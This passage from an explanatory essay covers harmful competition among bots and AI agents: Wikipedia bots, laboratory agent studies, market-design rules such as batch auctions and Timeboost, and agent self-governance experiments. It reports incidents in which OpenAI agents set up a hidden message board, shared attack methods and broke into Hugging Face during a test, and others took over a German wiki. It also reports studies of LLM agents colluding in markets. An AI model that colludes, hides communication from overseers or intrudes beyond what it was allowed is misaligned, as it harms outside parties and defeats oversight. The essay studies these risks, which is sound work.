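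Bots often repair redirects, which send readers from one page title to another. Suppose that "Motor car" redirects to "Automobile", and that editors then rename the article "Car". A bot changes the redirect so that "Motor car" leads straight to "Car". A year later, the editors return to the old name, and another bot points "Motor car" back to "Automobile", undoing the first bot's edit. Both edits were correct, and any disagreement was between the people who chose the article's name.

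The two studies used the same kind of record but interpreted it differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues used one definition to count reversals in 13 languages, because reading every case would have been impractical. But they counted a reversal whenever a page returned to an earlier state, and treated the count as a measure of conflict. To tell conflict from maintenance, researchers need to know what each bot was trying to achieve, or at least whether either would have behaved differently if the other had stopped.

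### Deployed agents that use up resources

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes language-model agents that ran continuously in a laboratory in February 2026. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had their own email accounts, storage and virtual machines. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks, and many tried to make them fail. The resulting problems included uncontrolled use of resources and *denial of service*, in which a system becomes too overloaded or damaged to work.

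One agent failed without being attacked. Its owner told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. The team first asked the agent to devise a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

Suppose two such agents each have one message from the other, and both check their email every half hour and answer every message in their inboxes. Each has two messages after the first check, four after the second, and 1,024 after ten checks, or five hours. They could soon fill a shared mail server, even though neither wants anything the other has.

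The laboratory agents rarely worked independently for long. They could schedule their own tasks, but they usually asked people for detailed instructions. The researchers had also given them unrestricted access to their machines and had not followed the software's security recommendations. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur.

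There is less evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't describe the real cases that inspired its experiment with three agents and one program, or say how many there were, so those cases may have been much milder than the conflicts in the experiment.

In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents cooperated instead of competing, and harmed an outside company. While taking a test of hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents were supposed to work independently but set up a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. The agents had reason to share what they found because they wanted the answers to the test, which one agent could use without leaving fewer for the others. Anderson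 cautions that many details are still unclear.

### Unreported incidents and unknown totals

The companies that run agents have the best records of what the agents did, but also a reason to keep embarrassing incidents private. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

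Victims often have incomplete records too. Weinberg found that most online collections don't recognise bot traffic until it affects their service, and that the software they use to count visitors isn't designed to count bots. A site with plenty of spare capacity may never investigate, so reports come mainly from sites that have already had trouble. When Wikimedia did investigate, it concentrated on OpenAI's agents, so we can't tell from its findings whether other companies' agents placed a smaller or larger load on its servers.

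Public incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, has a summary written by a program. According to the summary, the agents on the German wiki also attacked Hugging Face, but Fortune describes the attackers as another group of agents. Someone relying on the database could therefore count one large group instead of two.

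Calculating a failure rate requires both a complete list of incidents and the total number of times agents used shared systems, including the times they caused no trouble. If agents caused 20 serious outages in a year, the rate would be 1 in 100 for 2,000 uses but 1 in 10 million for 200 million uses. Only the companies that run the agents could supply most of that total, and they would have to agree on what counts as one use. A company's records might show one completed task for an agent that sent a single query and also for one that sent half a million over a weekend.

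## Tests of rules meant to limit the damage

Operators of exchanges, blockchains and shared computers have changed their rules to reduce the gains from harmful competition. Researchers have compared records from before and after some of these changes.

### Auctions that remove the prize for speed

Traders race on the London Stock Exchange because it handles messages one at a time. In a *frequent batch auction*, an exchange instead collects orders for a short, fixed interval and then executes them together at a single price. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest an interval of about a tenth of a second.

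Suppose again that a market maker is offering a share at £10.02 when news raises its value to £10.05. The market maker now has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If it reacts a tenth of a millisecond later than its fastest rival, the rival can beat it only when the news comes at the very end of the interval, about one time in a thousand. Even then, several rivals will want the share, and they have to outbid each other because arriving first no longer helps. Their bids push the price towards £10.05, which leaves little profit for the winner.

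Batching also has drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that even the most impatient traders have to wait for the auction, and nobody knows beforehand whether an order will execute. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Aldridge in which traders got 52% more total benefit from an ordinary exchange than from a batch auction. But that measure leaves out what firms spend on speed, and the harm from waiting depends on the time between auctions. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second.

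### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best field evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used batch auctions for decades. The exchange first shortened the interval between auctions, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that overall market quality improved as the interval fell from 25 seconds to 5. On 23 March 2020, the exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous matching for most of the trading day.

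*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) studied the 100 largest companies on the exchange. It compared the three months from November 2019 with the three months from May 2020, leaving out the first shock of the pandemic. The table divides the average spread into two parts, in Taiwan dollars per 10,000 traded.

| Part of the spread | Five-second auctions | Continuous trading |
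|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses as prices move against them | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Total | 22.4 | 23.5 |

To separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, they matched each company with a similar one in South Korea, where trading was continuous throughout. Relative to the Korean companies, the first part rose by 36%, the second fell by 11% and the total rose by 5%. Budish and colleagues' theory predicts the rise in market makers' losses. But these losses don't all come from latency arbitrage, because a market maker also loses when it trades with somebody who has better private information.

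Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. The firm is a large market maker, so it has a stake in the outcome. It reports that trading costs fell and that more than twice as many shares were on offer near the current price. Some of its evidence is weak. Before the switch, the exchange published only the orders left over after each auction, so the earlier count of shares on offer misses those that had just traded. The firm also claims a 15% gain in volume because trading rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong. That is a difference of 15 percentage points, but the gain relative to Hong Kong is only about 8%.

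According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a third study, by Lee and colleagues (2026), found that continuous trading made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but hardly changed the accuracy of large companies' prices. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in smaller companies' shares.

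Indriawan and colleagues likewise found that costs rose in the most heavily traded shares but not in the less active ones. Continuous trading therefore seems to do most harm where races are most common, and batching where trade is thin. Neither finding directly tests the proposal, because Taiwan's auctions lasted five seconds rather than the suggested tenth of a second.

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, though Turquoise, a trading platform of the London Stock Exchange, has held auctions every few seconds. Exchanges have a reason to hold back because they earn money from trading volume, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose after the switch. They think latency arbitrage probably caused the increase.

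Some European platforms hold frequent auctions, but in 2019 the European securities regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere. An auction that copies its price from a continuous market can protect its own orders, but it does not change the races in that market.

### Speed bumps and trading halts

A *speed bump* is a delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. If it delays every message equally, the fastest program's message still arrives first, so the delay affects the race only if some messages are exempt. Suppose an exchange waits one millisecond before processing orders that would trade against a standing offer, but processes withdrawals at once. A market maker can then react almost a millisecond later than its rivals and still withdraw a stale quote in time.

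The exemption also gives market makers an advantage over other investors when there is no public news. If an investor tries to buy shares on two exchanges at once, a market maker that sees the purchase on one can withdraw its offer on the other exchange during the delay. The investor then has to buy at a worse price.

A *trading halt* pauses order matching when prices move unusually fast. The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's newsletter, describes a rule that postpones matching in a share if its next price would be more than 3.5% above or below its average over the last five minutes. The halt gives people time to check what their programs are doing and gives new buyers time to arrive.

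The E-mini's price began to recover after a five-second trading halt during the Flash Crash, but one crash isn't enough evidence to tell whether the halt caused the recovery. The halt covered only one market, and individual shares and funds continued to trade at absurd prices for minutes afterwards. A halt can also increase selling pressure if traders expect it and rush to sell before it begins.

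### Selling the right to go first

A market operator can sell the advantage of going first instead of removing it. The money that bots would have spent on faster connections or repeated attempts then goes to the operator, which can use it for something else.

On Ethereum, private bidding ended most of the public fee wars by early 2021 but did not spread the power to order transactions more widely. Most validators now sell the right to fill their blocks to specialised builders, who bid against one another. Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024) report in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* that about 90% of blocks came from this auction and that three builders produced 80% of those between October 2023 and March 2024.

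Users can also auction their own orders. A user signs a statement of what they want to trade and the worst price they will accept, and market makers compete to fill it. This keeps the order out of the public queue, where sandwich bots look for trades to exploit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a study by Bachu and colleagues in which users got prices about 0.04% to 0.05% better than from a pool that sets prices by formula, or 40 to 50 cents on a $1,000 order. The improvement came mainly from access to more sellers on larger trades.

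The largest test of selling priority is Timeboost, which the rollup Arbitrum introduced in April 2025. Arbitrum used to process transactions in the order they arrived, so bots raced to be first. It now auctions an express lane for each minute. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and everybody else's transactions are delayed by 200 milliseconds.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) analysed 494,608 of these auctions in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, using data up to April 2026. The share of transactions that failed fell from 13.8% before Timeboost to 12.6% afterwards. In the express lane, 30.5% failed.

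Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost mostly moved spam into the express lane rather than removing it. The high failure rate in that lane is weak evidence for this on its own, because the lane's users are mostly arbitrage bots, which attempt riskier trades than ordinary users do. A fairer test would compare the same bots' failures before and after Timeboost. The small fall in the overall failure rate is also hard to interpret, because trading on Arbitrum changed in other ways over the same year.

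The evidence of concentration is much clearer. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos together won 99.74% of the auctions. Kairos buys the lane and charges other bots for each transaction they send through it. In February 2026, it introduced a service suited to arbitrage between Arbitrum and exchanges run by companies, which is the two trading firms' main business. The firms then appear to have become its customers and bid less often themselves. From the middle of that month, Kairos won about 91% of the auctions.

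Reselling access lowered the auction price, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. If two firms bid $30 and $25, the winner pays $25. If the second firm buys access from the winner instead of bidding, and the next bid is $3, the winner pays only $3. The average price had been about $10 to $30 a minute and fell to $5.65. Messias and Ferreira Torres warn that the system leaves room for collusion, but a reseller with a useful service would also lower the price without any agreement to keep bids low.

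Over the whole period, the auctions earned about $7.1 million for the organisation that governs Arbitrum. To that extent, money that bots would have spent on racing one another went to the organisation instead. However, nobody has measured how much bots still spend on speed. Winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks in their minute, but all other users faced the delay throughout that minute.

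### Dividing a computer among its users

An auction favours those who can pay, but universities and companies often want to share a group of computers fairly among their own users, who need processors and memory in different proportions. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) designed a rule for this case in *Dominant Resource Fairness*.

A user's *dominant resource* is the one of which the user needs the largest share. The rule lets users run as many tasks as possible while keeping their shares of their dominant resources equal. In the paper's example, to which I have added names, a system has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Bob's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Ann's dominant resource is memory, because each of her tasks takes 2/9 of it, and Bob's is processors, because each of his tasks takes 1/3 of them.

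| User | Tasks | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 12 GB | 12/18 = 2/3 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 2 GB | 6/9 = 2/3 |

All nine processors are now in use. If each user had received half of each resource, Ann could have run only 2.25 tasks and Bob 1.5.

Ghodsi and colleagues report that users had gamed earlier schemes. Yahoo divided its machines into separate slots for the two stages of a common kind of job. One user noticed that the first-stage slots were crowded and rewrote his jobs to do all the work in the second stage. Another company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so users added endless loops to their programs to make the machines look busy.

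Under dominant resource fairness, such lies don't help the user who tells them. To run more than three tasks, Ann would need more than 3 processors and more than 12 gigabytes, which would raise her dominant share above 2/3. Under the rule, Bob's share would also have to rise above 2/3, giving him more than 6 processors. Together they would need more than the 9 processors available. If Ann claims that each task needs 2 processors, for example, she ends up with enough memory for only 2.25 tasks.

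Ghodsi and colleagues built the rule into Mesos, a program that manages groups of computers, and found that it gave better throughput and fairer shares than dividing machines into slots. Their proof covers users who lie about what a task needs, but not users who register more than once. If Ann registers as two users, her accounts together get enough for about 4.2 tasks and Bob gets enough for 1.4. A company can check its employees' accounts, but a public website faces crawlers that hide behind millions of home internet addresses. The rule also doesn't discourage useless tasks, because nobody pays for what they use.

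### Agents that write their own laws

An operator sets the rules described so far, but in the long-lived commons Ostrom studied, most users could help change the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, tests whether language-model agents can govern themselves this way.

In GovSim-SelfGovern, his version of the GovSim fishery, five agents can propose laws as short computer programs after each month's catch. Software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the agents a preview of its effects before they vote. A law that wins a majority stays in force. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, move fish between agents and a shared treasury, or expel an agent.

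Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month and drops out for good if it runs short and has no savings. A lake with plenty of fish can supply 50 tons a month, and five agents need 35. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 tons, exactly enough for four agents. Rehm ran eight models five times in each setting. He counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 months and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled somebody.

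| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

All the groups could talk, which had already reduced overuse in the original GovSim, so the table shows the effect of laws beyond that of talking. The gain in the first row is uncertain. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm made six comparisons, and his correction for this raises the figure to 21%.

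When there were too few fish, agents proposed laws that could have saved the rest of the group and then voted them down. Across all the settings, 17% of proposals were expulsions whose preview named a victim, and only 1.6% of these expulsions passed, compared with 35% of limits on catches. Many of the expulsions were harsher than was needed to keep the lake healthy. In the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 that named victims would have removed at least two agents, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents facing expulsion voted for it 6% of the time, and those it would have spared voted for it 18% of the time.

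The votes depended heavily on how the law appeared on the ballot. Rehm took one law from a run and changed only when the expulsion would happen. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when it would come in a later month and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it. A group's laws may therefore depend on what the designer of the voting system chooses to display.

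Two changes raised the success rate in the harshest setting from 2.5% to 27.5%. The first let the agents reason at greater length, after which they proposed and passed more expulsions. The second added a treasury of 100 tons, enough to cover a monthly shortfall of 7 tons for 14 months. With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

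Rules that a designer enforces from outside the agents have worked better in some tests than rules written in the agents' prompts. In *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied agents that sell a product and choose how much to supply. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, but in only 5.6% when a separate program looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list. A ban written in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference.

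Ren and colleagues tested reputation in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-Based MASs*. Their agents formed opinions of one another from experience and gossip, and could cut ties with those they distrusted. This kept cooperation going in three simulated settings, partly because exploitative agents became isolated. Like some of Ostrom's conditions, reputation depends on agents recognising each other, so an owner who can restart a bot under a new name can escape a bad reputation.

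In these experiments, an outside program supplies the rules, whereas in Rehm's the agents vote on them. The program can penalise agents without their approval, but only for behaviour its designer knew to look for, and somebody must have authority over all the agents.

Longer reasoning does not reliably limit the damage either. It helped Rehm's agents, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often contributed less to a common fund than ordinary models did, even though the agents could join a group that punished free-riders. Reasoning may help an agent see both what the group needs and how to profit while others provide it.

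### Restraining or hardening the agents

A developer who can't change the rules can change the agent instead, for example by limiting how hard it optimises. A *quantilizer*, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, picks at random from its best-scoring options rather than always taking the top one. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, and the one with the highest score would be disastrous in a way the score doesn't measure. An ordinary optimiser would always choose that plan, but a quantilizer picking from the top 100 would have a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

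Such limits don't protect an agent from exploiters, as Manheim warns. A quantilizer's random choice protects it when bad plans are rare, but an opponent can make them common. Suppose an opponent adds 100 bad plans to the original 1,000, and all of them look better than the honest ones. The top tenth now contains 110 plans, 100 of them the opponent's, so the quantilizer picks a bad plan 91% of the time.

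One agent's restraint doesn't protect a shared resource, because the others can take what it leaves. An owner who runs a restrained agent therefore gives something up and may get little in return. Manheim expects constant pressure to put performance before safety, and thinks once unsafe agents are in wide use, safer ones probably couldn't stop the failures.

He is more hopeful about formal safety guarantees where people understand the system well. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model of safe behaviour for self-driving cars relies on the well-known physics of how cars move and stop. There are no comparable laws for predicting how a rival will bargain. Human oversight is also limited, because many systems already act too fast for a person to follow.

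The other option is to make the agent more difficult to exploit by training it against opponents that cheat. But an agent that learns to recognise tricks can also use them, and Anthropic dropped such training for Opus 4.8 because it had made Opus 4.7 less honest. The training might also make an agent quicker to assume that its rivals are hostile, which is how the fights over Anthropic's shared program began.

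Some ways of protecting an agent don't teach it to attack others. A learner with low swap regret limits what an opponent can gain from it in a long repeated game, without needing to know any tricks. An owner can also put safeguards outside the agent, for instance by allowing it to pay only suppliers that a person has approved. This would stop some frauds without changing how the agent treats its rivals, but it would keep the agent from using a good new supplier until somebody had checked it.

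### Proposals without tests

Larger proposals would redesign the setting in which agents meet. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to form their own economy, and suggest that people design it before it develops by accident. They use the word *permeability* for how easily events in that economy affect the human one. If agents paid one another in a separate currency, for example, controls on exchanging it for ordinary money might keep a crash among the agents from spreading to the human economy.

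Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which agents bargain for their users. If two assistants want the same holiday flat, one could give way and receive credit to spend on something its user wants more. This would turn a conflict into a trade, but only if the assistants bargain equally well. The researchers acknowledge that people with more capable agents would probably get better deals, as those with Opus agents did in Project Deal.

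They point out that an agent economy with no links to the human one would be useless, so any insulation has to be partial. Insulation would also require cooperation, because no single company controls how permeable the economy is. A firm that connected its agents directly to ordinary markets might gain while others bore part of the risk. A few bidders dominated Timeboost within a year, which is a reason for caution about the auctions as well.

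*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, starts with the question of who can act. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can set limits for each and switch any of them off. If several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents, and the rest depends on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, no authority covers everyone, and an organisation may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

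Most remedies with good evidence belong to the first two cases. A stock exchange can change how it matches orders, and a company can decide how to divide its computers. Wikimedia can limit what crawlers take from its own servers, but it can't make them identify themselves or slow down elsewhere. The Gradient Institute's framework helps an organisation work out which controls it could apply in each case, but nobody has tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures.
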